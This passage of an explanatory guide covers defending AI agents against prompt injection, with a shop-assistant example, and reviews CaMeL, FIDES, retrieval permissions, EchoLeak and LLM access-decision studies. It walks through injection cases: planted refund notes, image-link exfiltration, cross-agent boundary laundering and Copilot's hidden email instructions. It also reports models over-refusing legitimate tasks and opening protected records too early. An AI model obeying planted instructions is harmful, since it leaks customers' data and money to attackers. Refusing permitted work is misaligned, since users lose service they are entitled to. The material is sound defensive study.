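4. **Count recent refunds.** The code counts them for this customer and for the assistant as a whole, so that many small refunds can't add up unnoticed.
5. **Decide.** The policy engine applies the refund rule and the limits to these facts, and the code fails closed.
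6. **Execute.** The code reserves the amount against the order before paying. It also gives the refund a unique reference, so that the payment company ignores a repeated request after a timeout.
7. **Log and reply.** The log records the session, the call exactly as the model wrote it, the facts, the decision and the result. The model gets a short answer, which is the same for a stranger's order as for an order that doesn't exist.

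Without the reservation in step 6, two refund calls that arrive together could both pass the check before either refund is recorded, and the shop would pay $60 twice for the same kettle. Agents can make several tool calls at once, so this can happen without an attacker.

Suppose customer 4471 asks for her money back, and the assistant reads the notes on her order. One note, from an outside seller, contains a planted instruction to refund order 88107 for customer 5120 as well. The model writes two calls. The first is `refund(order = 90312, amount = 60)`. The second is `refund(order = 88107, amount = 180, customer = 5120)`, which the code rejects in step 1 because the tool has no input for a customer. The model then tries again without it:

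| Check | Kettle refund | Planted refund, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Valid | Valid |
| Customer, from the session | 4471 | 4471 |
| Owner of the order | 4471 | 5120 |
| Amount, and amount still refundable | $60 of $60 | $180 of $180 |
| Days since purchase, limit 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Refunds today, limit 3 | None | One |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The second refund fails only the ownership check, but one failed check is enough for the code to refuse it. The code didn't have to recognise the note as an attack, and it would have refused the same call if the customer had mistyped her order number.

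### Who fills in each input

Having ordinary code fill in some of a tool's inputs, so that the model can't choose them, is called parameter binding. Developers can go through every input and work out what an attacker could do by choosing its value:

| Possible input | Who should supply it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `customer` | The session | A free choice opens every account |
| `pay_to` | The payment record | An attacker could divert a genuine refund |
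| `order` | The model, subject to the ownership check | The customer may have several orders |
| `amount` | The model, subject to the limits | Some refunds are partial |
| `note_to_staff` | The model, with a length limit | No rule can judge the contents |

The `pay_to` input would be easy to overlook, but planted text could use it to send the kettle refund to the attacker's card. The order belongs to the customer, the amount is correct and she asked for a refund, so a rule that checks only those facts would allow the payment.

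Binding more of a tool call's inputs in code also prevents accidental errors. If the model misreads order 90312 as 90321 and the customer owns both orders, the ownership check passes and she gets a refund for the wrong item. The code can avoid this by taking the order number from the page where she pressed "Problem with this order".

The values that the model does supply are still untrusted after the call passes the check. The refund code should use a parameterised query, because pasting these values into a database command would leave it open to SQL injection. Staff software should display the note as plain text. If another model reads the note later, it may follow an instruction written there.

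### Narrow tools and general ones

The procedure is manageable because a refund call has only two values from the model. Suppose the developers instead gave the assistant a database shell, `run_sql(query)`, which carries out any command the model writes. The enforcement point would then have to predict the effect of arbitrary database code. A dishonest customer might persuade the model to run this command:

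`UPDATE orders SET paid = 200 WHERE id = 90312`

She could then use the refund tool to get $200 back on a $60 kettle. Every check on the refund would pass, because the general tool had changed the data those checks use.

OWASP recommends replacing open-ended tools with specific ones. For example, an application that only needs to write a file should have a file-writing tool and no access to a command shell. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried and stopped using but left available to the model.

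Restricting permissions in the system behind a tool limits the damage that mistakes in the tool can do. An assistant that recommends products may only need to read the products table, and the database can enforce that limit on the assistant's account. If the shop's assistant used an account that could read only the current customer's orders, even a database shell would be much less dangerous, though it would still be harder to check than a function that looks up an order.

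Narrow tools take work to build, and an assistant that has only narrow tools can't help with requests that nobody anticipated. These drawbacks are minor for a shop with a few standard tasks. But a programming assistant can hardly work without a command shell, so its developers have to restrict what the shell can reach, for instance by running it on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials.

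### Permitted calls that serve an attacker

Suppose the shop adds `send_email(to, body)` so that customers can forward receipts to their accountants. An attacker plants a note with instructions for the model to send a customer's home address and order history to the attacker's mailbox. The customer is allowed to read her own orders and send email, so the enforcement point allows every call. It receives the recipient's email address and the body text, but has no information about where they came from.

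The simplest remedy is to narrow the tool. If it sends receipts only to addresses the customer has entered on a page outside the chat, the attacker can't choose the recipient. This works for receipts, but a general office assistant has to send many kinds of text to many people.

Data can also leave without a tool call. Invicti notes that the 2026 list covers programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's output. If the shop's chat window loads images from any website, planted text can lead the model to write an image link that contains the customer's home address. Her browser then sends that address to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. The shop should therefore treat the assistant's replies as another route by which data can leave, and its chat window should load images only from the shop's own servers.

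### Planning before reading strangers' text

Several designs limit the influence of planted text by controlling what the model has read when it chooses its actions. They differ in how much freedom they leave the assistant:

| Design | How it works in the shop | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The model picks from prepared actions and never sees the results | It can't discuss what it finds |
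| Plan first | The model lists its tool calls before reading any notes, and the code runs only those calls | It can't react to surprises |
| Isolated readers | A model without tools reads each note and returns a fixed answer, such as "faulty: yes" | Details get lost |
| Two models | One model plans without seeing strangers' text, and another reads that text without having tools | It takes more work to build |

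The last of these is Willison's Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL, a design from 2025, builds on it by having the planning model write a short program, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. If the customer asks the assistant to email her sister a summary of the seller's reply, the program might be:

```
reply   = read_seller_reply(order = 90312)
summary = reader_model("Summarise this reply", reply)
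send_email(to = "ana@example.com", body = summary)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before the reply is opened, and it never sees the reply's contents. A planted instruction to send a second email has no effect, because the program has no step that sends one and the reading model has no tools. If the program includes alternatives, such as one action for a yes and another for a no, the reply can still determine which one runs, but it can't add a new one.

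A fixed program doesn't protect the data that moves through it. The seller can still plant a false statement in the summary. And if the customer had asked the assistant to write to "the address in the reply", the seller would choose the recipient. To address this, CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that records which values each result depends on and applies security policies before each tool call. A policy could block an email that contains private order details if the recipient has no right to read them.

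### How well CaMeL works

*AgentDojo* is a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, some of which include planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks and performed comparably on its tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether the protection still works when several agents work together. They built three agents that all ran CaMeL and used GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent had to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction for the system to email the data to an outside address, and the notification agent did so.

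The first two agents had treated the database text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. The paper calls this boundary laundering. It also proves that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan, provided the agents can use one tool's result in the next call.

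The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents in two. One part contains instructions, and the other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers divided *AgentDojo*'s tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
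|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any version of CaMeL either, but that result is weaker evidence of security. With no successes in 949 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Multi-CaMeL's zero comes from a mechanism that should also work against attacks outside the benchmark, if the interpreter has no bugs. GPT-5.5 alone relies only on its training, and the paper cites large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried.

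The researchers ran these tests without any data policies, so the results show that CaMeL protects the plan but don't measure how well it prevents private data from going to the wrong person. Adding data policies could also block some legitimate tasks that succeeded in these tests.

These restrictions already reduce task completion considerably. On *AssetOpsBench*, a set of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. More capable models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, although the trend wasn't entirely consistent on the multi-agent version of *AgentDojo*. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of that benchmark's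 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated them with attacks, so its results there are hard to interpret.

Some tasks fail because the plan can't change after the agent learns something new. Developers also have to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, since the planning model writes code to process results it hasn't seen. The researchers regard this as a modest, one-time job. It would be for the shop's few tools, but a company that connects an agent to hundreds of outside tools would have to keep the descriptions up to date.

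### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES attaches labels to data instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. One label records whether the data is trustworthy and another who may read it, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes. Ordinary code then uses the labels to decide whether a tool call may go ahead. In a simple version of such a scheme, a result *z* that depends on *x* and *y* gets these labels:

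trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Anyone may read the shop's returns policy, but only the customer and the shop may read her order history. Only those two may therefore read a summary of both, and the code can block emailing it to anyone else.

But labels spread, because everything the model writes after reading a single untrusted note might depend on that note. The rules may then block most of its tools for the rest of the conversation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which reduces this problem by hiding tool results from the planning model, but only those that would make the conversation less trustworthy or more confidential. It stores them in variables that the model can't read. The model can still see everything else and adjust its plan, which CaMeL's prewritten program can't do as freely.

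FIDES can also inspect a hidden variable through a question with a restricted answer. If the code accepts only "yes" or "no" to "Does the seller agree to a refund?", the seller can lie but can't pass on a new instruction.

This works only if the labels are correct. A label should depend on who wrote the text, not on where the shop stores it. Otherwise, a developer might label the seller's note as trusted because it is stored in the shop's own database, which is trusted.

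*Progent* (2025) is closer to the shop's check on each call, because developers wrap an agent's tools in code that compares each call with a policy. They write some general rules, and a model can add restrictions based on the user's request. After a tool call, a model can judge whether the result requires a change to those restrictions. This adapts permissions to the current task, as the intersection rule for tokens does, without requiring developers to foresee every task.

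Policy updates are the riskiest part, because an attacker may have planted text in a tool result, such as a note that the task now requires sending email to a new address. It would be safer to let the model tighten the policy freely but loosen it only within limits that a person has written. Even a correct rule about recipients doesn't track whether an email's text came from a confidential document, so Progent doesn't replace the labels in FIDES or the dependency records in CaMeL. CaMeL's test results don't carry over to Progent or FIDES, because each system enforces something different.

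With its three original tools, the shop's assistant probably doesn't need any of these designs. Refunds go back to the original card, address changes need confirmation outside the chat, and no tool can send data to a recipient an attacker chooses. CaMeL would probably add little security and cause the assistant to fail more requests. That changes if the shop lets the model read sellers' notes and, in the same conversation, use a new tool that can email anyone.

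An assistant for support staff needs data tracking sooner, because employees are allowed to read every customer's orders. A customer who can't open anyone else's order could plant text in a support ticket that gets an employee's assistant to open it. As NTT Data points out, the 2026 list describes this kind of attack, in which the planted text makes a model act with its user's greater authority.

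## Limiting what the model can read

If a support worker's assistant is allowed to open every order, it can repeat any of them in a reply. Everything in a model's context can influence what it writes, and nothing inside the model reliably separates text it may use from text it may reveal. Reading therefore needs its own access check, which ordinary code must make before the text reaches the model. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a system for organisations that share one assistant, and assumes that the model may leak anything in its context.

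### How retrieval works

Assistants usually answer questions about company documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input:

1. When somebody adds a document, software cuts it into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores them.
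3. When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too.
4. The search returns the passages with the closest vectors, perhaps the top five.
5. The application puts those passages into the context with the question, and the model writes an answer.

None of these steps considers who is asking. If a customer asks why her kettle leaks, the closest match may be a stranger's complaint about the same kettle, with his name and address in it. When Arceo and Narsing searched a shared index without a permission check, other organisations' data came back in 98–100% of their probes. With the check, none did. For a user u and a question q, they require the search to return only

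{d : relevance(q, d) > θ and permitted(u, d)}

where θ is the minimum relevance score.

### Before the search, after it, or in the model

Developers can apply the permission condition at three points. Recall here means the share of relevant passages the user is allowed to read that reach the model.

| Where permission applies | What can leak | Cost in speed | Cost in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during the search | Passages with wrong permission data | The index has to handle filters, sometimes with extra copies | Little, if the index handles filters well |
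| After the search, before the model | The same, plus anything another component reads before the filter | One permission check per candidate | High when forbidden passages fill the candidate list |
| In the model's instructions | Anything the search returns | No permission checks, but a longer input | Forbidden passages crowd out permitted ones |

Filtering after the search is easy to add to an existing system. *RAG Authorization*, a guide from the makers of the OpenFGA authorisation engine, recommends checking the user's permissions after retrieval, before any documents reach the model. The software can check each retrieved document, or fetch a list of everything the user may read and keep only the retrieved documents on that list.

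When the filter runs after the search, forbidden passages use up places among the candidates. Suppose 4,000 of the shop's notes mention broken kettles, three of them belong to the customer, and all match her question about equally well. A search that fetches 20 candidates and then filters them has only about a 1.5% chance of finding even one of her notes. Fetching more candidates helps but takes longer. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that can filter during the search, and they measured negligible delay from their checks.

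Filtering during the search can miss passages the user is permitted to read, because large indexes save time by examining only some of the vectors, and most of those may belong to other people. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) groups passages that the same people are allowed to read, and copies some of them within a storage budget. Updating such an index efficiently when somebody loses access is still an open problem.

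Studies disagree on how much unauthorised text is exposed when a system filters results after the search. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. But in the tests of an assistant's memory in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), a filter after the search kept every forbidden item out of the model's context. The studies probably differ in what they count as exposure. Many systems use another model to reorder the search results, and if the filter runs after that step, a model has already read the forbidden text. Placing the filter directly after the search avoids this.

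Whichever position developers choose, ordinary code should do the filtering. *ARBITER* (2025) used a model to judge which passages suited a user's role. It was right 85% of the time, and its creators don't consider it ready for deployment. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter did slightly better. They also describe a database that cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries by enforcing permissions on each row. This protection depends on correct labels, and another system they cover was still vulnerable when 5–10% of its labels were wrong.

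Checking the finished answer is a weak substitute for limiting what the model can read. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who asked three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one small model, because the model could state them in other words.

### Stale permissions and shared caches

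A filter inside the index usually relies on a copy of each document's permissions. If a manager removes a contractor's access at nine in the morning and the index updates at midnight, the contractor can query the documents for another 15 hours. The application can prevent this by checking the few passages the search returns against the live permissions. Checking five passages adds little work, and if the permission service fails, the application should pass none of them to the model. A recheck can't correct permissions that were wrong at the source, a problem that *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) leaves to future work.

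Deleted documents can also stay in the index, because some indexes only mark a vector as deleted. Liu and colleagues cite research that recovered text from such vectors, which was possible until the index was rebuilt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that software can turn a vector back into most of its text, so anyone who can read the index can in effect read the documents. It adds that early versions of several vector databases had no authentication at all.

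A cache, which stores results for reuse, can bypass a working filter. Suppose the shop saves answers under the wording of the question. If one customer asks "Where is my order?", the next person to type the same words gets the first customer's delivery address. The cache should store each private answer under both the customer and the question, and discard it when permissions change. Cached tool results need the same treatment.

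If an employee loses access to a file halfway through a chat, passages from it that are already in the context stay there. Arceo and Narsing recommend authorising again on every turn. The application also has to remove the passages the employee can no longer access, along with any of the model's replies that drew on them.

### Memory and merged summaries

Some assistants keep a long-term memory of facts from past conversations, which may have had different participants. Liu labels each fact with its audience, the people present when somebody said it. Ordinary code lets a fact into the context only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience:

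current viewers ⊆ audience(fact)

If a customer tells the assistant privately that the kettle is a present for her sister, the assistant can recall this in later private chats with her, but not in a group chat that includes the sister. When the software can't identify everyone present, it lets the assistant read only public facts.

Liu tested this on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. A memory searched by relevance alone put forbidden facts into 82% of contexts, while the labelled memory put them into none of 200,000. The labels also raised recall from 67% to 97%, because other people's facts no longer displaced the right ones. Even without labels, only 7 of 9,984 answers substituted another person's fact for the right one, though that doesn't measure how much a determined questioner could extract. The histories came from a single generator designed to include competing facts, so real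 assistants may gain less.

Summaries need labels too. As in FIDES, only people who may read every source may read the result. If the customer and the shop may read one note, and only the shop and the courier may read another, then only the shop may read a summary of both. Repeated merging can leave a summary that hardly anyone may read, so it is often better to write a separate summary for each audience. Asking a model to leave out the private parts of a merged summary would make permissions depend on the model again.

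Many companies also place assistants in team chat channels. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* warns that these systems authorise the retrieval but don't check who will see the answer. A manager who is allowed to read salary data could reveal it to the whole team by asking about it in the channel. Applying the audience rule to documents as well would prevent this.

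### Secrets and rules in the system prompt

The system prompt is the developer's standing text at the start of the model's input, such as "You are the shop's support assistant." An attacker can try to make the model repeat it, just as they might with an access token in the context. Researchers described this attack, called prompt leaking, in 2022. Developers are tempted to put passwords, discount codes and access rules in the system prompt because users don't normally see it. A sensible test is whether the shop could publish its system prompt without giving an attacker anything useful.

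A model may also fail to follow an access rule in its system prompt even when nobody is attacking it. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method, SudoLM, which it describes as relying only on permission labels in the system prompt. Across three small models, users with a valid permission for the wrong subject got past the restriction 79–100% of the time without any special wording, compared with 4–18% for users with no permission. The models had apparently learned to check whether a permission was present, but not whether it matched the question.

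The system prompt can still usefully state the model's limits, provided other software enforces them. A line such as "You can only see this customer's orders" saves pointless tool calls and helps the model explain a refusal.

### Training and testing models as gatekeepers

OrgAccess, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can apply role-based rules. Each item gives the model a user's permissions and a request, and the model must answer with full, partial or rejected access. Industry professionals helped choose the 40 kinds of permission, including ones for regions, budgets and outside suppliers. Easy items involve one permission, medium items three and hard items five.

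The results are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses cases of a given answer or gives that answer wrongly (1 is perfect). GPT-4.1 scored 0.72–0.86 on easy items, depending on the correct answer, but 0.25–0.27 on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same.

The hard scores are suspiciously low, since guessing at random among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. Either the models made systematic mistakes or some of the expected answers are wrong. The model Mistral Small 3.1 wrote most of the items from human examples, but when tested it gave the expected answer to only 22% of the hard ones. Reviewers also had to correct or regenerate about 750 explanations in the hard set. The drop in scores from one permission to three is better evidence of a real weakness, because the medium scores are well above guessing.

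OrgAccess also leaves out much of what a real system does. The model gets every relevant permission in its input, so it doesn't have to look any up. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) argues that such benchmarks capture the idea of restriction but not how access control works in practice, and adds databases with limits on particular tables and columns. The models tested on OrgAccess are from early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

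Chain-of-Authorization, published in March 2026, tries to train the missing skill into the model. Li and colleagues put permission labels on the user, the retrieved passages and the tools. They then trained three small models to write out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match, before answering. If X is the labelled input, T this written check and Y the answer, the model computes

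P(T, Y | X) = P(T | X) × P(Y | X, T)

so the answer depends on a check that the model has just written itself. The training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong one and none.

In tests on five datasets covering built-in knowledge, retrieved passages and tool calls, the trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. When users had the right permission, the models were usually about as accurate as models with ordinary training, though one model's accuracy fell from 67% to 57% on a general-knowledge test. Users with the wrong permission who tried attacks such as appeals to authority succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. The smallest model did worse with users who had no permission at all, answering 6.5% of their questions without any attack.

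These are good results for a model, but the attack tests covered only one dataset, about hazardous knowledge stored in the model itself. They didn't include text planted in retrieved passages, which is the main danger in RAG. The permission labels were also simple, and the retrieval tests used document titles in place of access rights. When the researchers inserted a false "mismatch" into the written check, the model refused requests it should have allowed. They present this as proof that the check controls the answer. It also suggests that an attacker would try to make the model write "match".

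Current models are better at judging permissions, but they often open protected records too early. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 office tasks, each with an authorised and an unauthorised version. In some tasks, the agent had to confirm a condition before opening a protected record. In the unauthorised versions of these tasks, Gemini 4 Neon opened a record too early 82% of the time, though it never carried out a forbidden action such as a payment. Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the model had enough evidence. The 78.3% figure partly reflects how many tasks restricted reading.

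In a separate set of 12 such tasks, a short checklist of what to confirm raised success to 97–100% for all four models tested. Developers who rely on an agent's judgement should supply one. But the benchmark's software carried out every read the agent requested. If the record system had checked the condition itself, a premature read would have returned nothing, even without a checklist.

Agents also rarely ask for the facts that such a judgement needs. In 90 trials with ten models, *EAIR* (2026) gave agents a way to ask about a requester's authorisation. The agents used it eight times, each time for a business question such as which fiscal year applied, and never asked who the requester was or what that person was allowed to receive. The test system was deliberately vulnerable, so the trials don't show how often this happens in practice.

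### EchoLeak

Permission-aware retrieval can still leak data to outsiders, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee, its reply could send confidential company data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

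Every read was authorised, since the employee was entitled to see both the email and the files. But Copilot put an outsider's text and the company's confidential data into the same context, with no boundary between them. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim called this an "LLM scope violation". There was a boundary between Copilot's replies and the outside world, but it had gaps. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes more generally that checking a user's identity before retrieval can't stop instructions hidden in documents that the user is allowed to read.

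Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). No one is known to have used the flaw against a customer.

One of Reddy and Gujral's recommendations is to separate outside text from internal text. They suggest, for example, marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it. This may help, but it relies on the model to enforce the boundary. It is safer to exclude outside emails from any context that contains confidential files. But the assistant then can't compare a supplier's offer with an internal budget in one answer, so a company might exclude outside emails by default and let employees add particular ones themselves.

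### Order notes in the shop

The shop's assistant needs order notes, but it doesn't need to search everybody's notes by meaning. An order number identifies the right record exactly, so an ordinary database query will do:

`SELECT text FROM order_notes WHERE order_id = ? AND owner = ? AND customer_may_read = true`

The model supplies the order number, and the code takes the owner from the login session. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) advises checking separately which records, business areas and fields a user may see, all outside the model and before the query runs. Here the last condition keeps out staff remarks, such as a suspicion of fraud, that the customer shouldn't read even on her own order. The database should also enforce ownership on each row, so that a developer who forgets the owner condition in a later query doesn't expose every customer's notes.

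Every copy of a customer's data needs the same separation. The shop files cached notes, chat history and any long-term memory under the customer's number, and starts an empty context whenever a different account logs in. If the session doesn't identify a customer, the tool returns nothing. Only the returns policy and product manuals go into the shared search index. If staff want the assistant to learn from old complaints, they can write a help article without personal details and have someone check it before adding it to the index.

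A seller can still plant an instruction in a note on customer 4471's order, and it may mislead her. But customer 5120's notes never enter her session, so no instruction can make the model reveal them there.

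## Letting a model decide who gets access

Every check described so far applies a rule written in advance. Suppose a customer tries to return a toaster after 34 days and explains that she was in hospital when the 30-day refund period ended. She gets no refund under the rule, although a sensible clerk might make an exception. Some researchers propose letting a language model make such decisions. The model would then be in the granting role, where a wrong answer does the most damage.

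### Why anyone would want this

The right access decision often depends on context that is hard to capture in a rule. A travel app has a good reason to ask for a phone's location if the user has just tapped "Around current location", but not if she is planning a trip three months away. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), an ETH Zurich and Huawei study of phone permissions, used both requests. A rule about travel apps and location can't distinguish between them, and nobody can write a rule for every button in every app.

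The usual alternative is to ask the user, but users often decide badly. The study's participants refused only 55% of requests for data that the app plainly didn't need. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that people commonly grant too much or too little, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Agents make asking harder, because a task such as booking a flight can require several pieces of personal data, and people tire of approving each one.

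### A judge that scores risk and doubt

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, start from task-based access control, an older scheme in which a program gets the permissions for one task and loses them when the task ends. The permissions come from a table of known tasks, so the table has no entry when an agent devises a new one. The three researchers, who work at Cisco, replace the table with a model:

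1. The agent states its goal, such as reading the day's sales leads and posting their number to a Slack channel.
2. The model receives the goal, some security principles and a list of tools with risk scores. Reading leads scores 3 out of 10, and posting to Slack scores 2.
3. The model writes a policy listing the operations the task needs. It also works out the overall risk R, for example as the highest score among those tools (here 3).
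4. It estimates its own uncertainty v, from 0 to 1. One way is to run it several times and measure how much its plans differ.
5. Ordinary code compares both numbers with thresholds, for instance:

escalate to a person if R > 8 or v > 0.6; otherwise approve

The sales report gets 3 and 0.1, so the agent receives its token at once. A plan to isolate a hacked database gets 9.5 and 0.75, partly because it changes a firewall, so a security officer has to approve it.

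Both cases are invented, and the paper has no dataset, experiment or score. It also doesn't test the design against attacks. It warns that an agent could word its goal to obtain excessive permissions, but leaves defences to future work. A goal that misleads the model could also make it report low risk and little doubt, and the code would then approve the request. R is the highest of a few numbers, so code could calculate it from the policy without a model, which would remove part of this weakness.

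The risk score R can be correct for each action and still miss the risk of combining them. Reading leads and posting to Slack are each low-risk, but together they could be used to publish the whole customer list, and the highest score would still be 3.

### Seven homework rules

Zisad and Hasan (2026) propose a single model, LLMAC, to replace separate access-control schemes based on roles, attributes and ownership. LLMAC is Mistral 7B, a small open model, further trained on access decisions. It takes a request with some context and returns allow or deny, with an explanation.

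The test system handled homework under seven rules, one of which forbids grading an assignment before it has two reviews. A program generated 10,000 requests and computed the correct answers from the rules, and the two researchers used a tenth of these records for training. LLMAC scored 98.5%, compared with 58.5% for an attribute-based system, 27.5% for an ownership-based one and 14.5% for a role-based one. All of LLMAC's errors were on requests to replace an assignment.

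The systems the model was compared with were weak. The attribute-based system got every grading request wrong, even though `reviews >= 2` is an ordinary attribute condition. The program that computed the correct answers would have scored 100% if it had been used as the access check. So a model can learn to copy seven rules almost perfectly, but that isn't a reason to replace the rules with a model. The test didn't include requests that the rules don't cover, which are the only ones a shop might need a model for.

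The explanations are meant to help auditors. But in one printed example, the model denies a user permission to grade an assignment because grading needs at least two reviews, even though the assignment's name indicates that it has two. The name may be only a label, but the printed input includes no review count to check this against. Zisad and Hasan also didn't test the system against attacks, and they leave prompt injection to future work.

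### The phone-permission study

Groschupp and colleagues provide much better evidence, because they compared models with people. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users in the UK and the US across 111 tasks. In each task, one of 14 popular apps requested access to something such as the camera, contacts or location. In 84 tasks, participants saw only the app's name and the permission. The other 27 described what the user was doing.

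The researchers classed six of those 27 requests as ones to allow, because the user's chosen action was impossible without the permission. They classed another six as ones to refuse, because the request brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the situation. In one of these, Instagram requested camera access after the user liked a post. The remaining 15 were matters of preference.

Six models decided the same tasks. All of them allowed the six necessary requests, but they differed on the six to refuse:

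| Who decided | Agreement with the majority of participants | Refused, of the six to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 6 |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 84% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 3 |
| Majority of participants | – | 4 |

Agreement with the majority is a poor guide to safety. Grok 3 agreed almost as often as GPT-4.1 but granted half the requests it should have refused. Some models accepted plausible excuses, such as that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. Six requests are too few to rank models, and all six models are now old.

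The researchers then personalised two of the models by adding each participant's short statement of preferences to the input. GPT-4o's agreement with individual users rose from 66.5% to 70.4%. The share of decisions in which it allowed something the user had refused fell from 16.4% to 10.4%, while the share in which it refused something the user had allowed rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. The effect varied widely between users, with agreement rising by 55 percentage points for one and falling by 33 for another. Some of the users with the largest falls had made decisions that contradicted their own statements. With Mistral, personalisation doubled the rate of over-permissive decisions on the six requests that should have been refused, from 4.4% to 8.8%.

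A user's past decisions may be a better guide than their statements, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues built a system that learns from a user's earlier choices and those of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 66.9% without the user's history. But when Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each user's earlier decisions, agreement fell by about a percentage point and the model mainly became stricter.

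Participants also saw some of the model's decisions, with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model's decision differed from the participant's own, and participants accepted the model's choice 49% of the time. They did so in about 60% of cases where the model was stricter, but in only 27% of cases where it allowed access they had refused. Some may have noticed a careless mistake of their own, and others may just have found the explanation persuasive, but the study can't distinguish between these reasons.

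The paper's overall estimate that the model succeeds 79–99% of the time is too generous, because it counts every agreement between user and model as a success, even when both allowed a request they should have refused. For the six requests that should have been refused, this method gives a success rate of 93.5%, but the personalised GPT-4o refused them only 86.5% of the time. It still did clearly better than the participants, who refused them 55% of the time.

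### Requests written to persuade

That one-in-seven rate comes from a test without attackers. Groschupp and colleagues allowed for apps that ask for more than they need, but assumed that none would try to trick the model. An app could do this by hiding instructions in what it displays, or by stating in its description that it needs location access at all times. App makers write those descriptions and may profit from the data, so the assumption wouldn't hold for long in a real system.

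*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trustworthy facts help models decide which requests to carry out. Ten models received pairs of nearly identical office requests, one authorised and one not. Without information to tell the two apart, models handled both correctly in 5.8% of pairs, which reflects chance. The score rose to 49% when trusted software supplied the user's permissions, the author of each document and whether the software had verified that author. With these facts, models refused 86% of unauthorised requests but failed to carry out 37% of authorised ones, sometimes only because the material was sensitive. When a document contained a forged label or permission, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs, though six of the ten models never did.

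Newer models have similar trouble. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on Zhao and Lin's office tasks, handling both the authorised and unauthorised versions of a task correctly 59.8% of the time, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. When the four strongest configurations checked the record that determined whether a request was authorised before acting, they avoided violations in at least 97% of unauthorised cases. Code should therefore probably fetch that record and give it to the model, though the runs in which the models found it may have been easier.

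For two of the three kinds of task in *SudoBench*, software can identify unauthorised requests by checking them against the list of permissions. A model is worth considering only for requests that this check can't settle.

### Asking a person when the model is unsure

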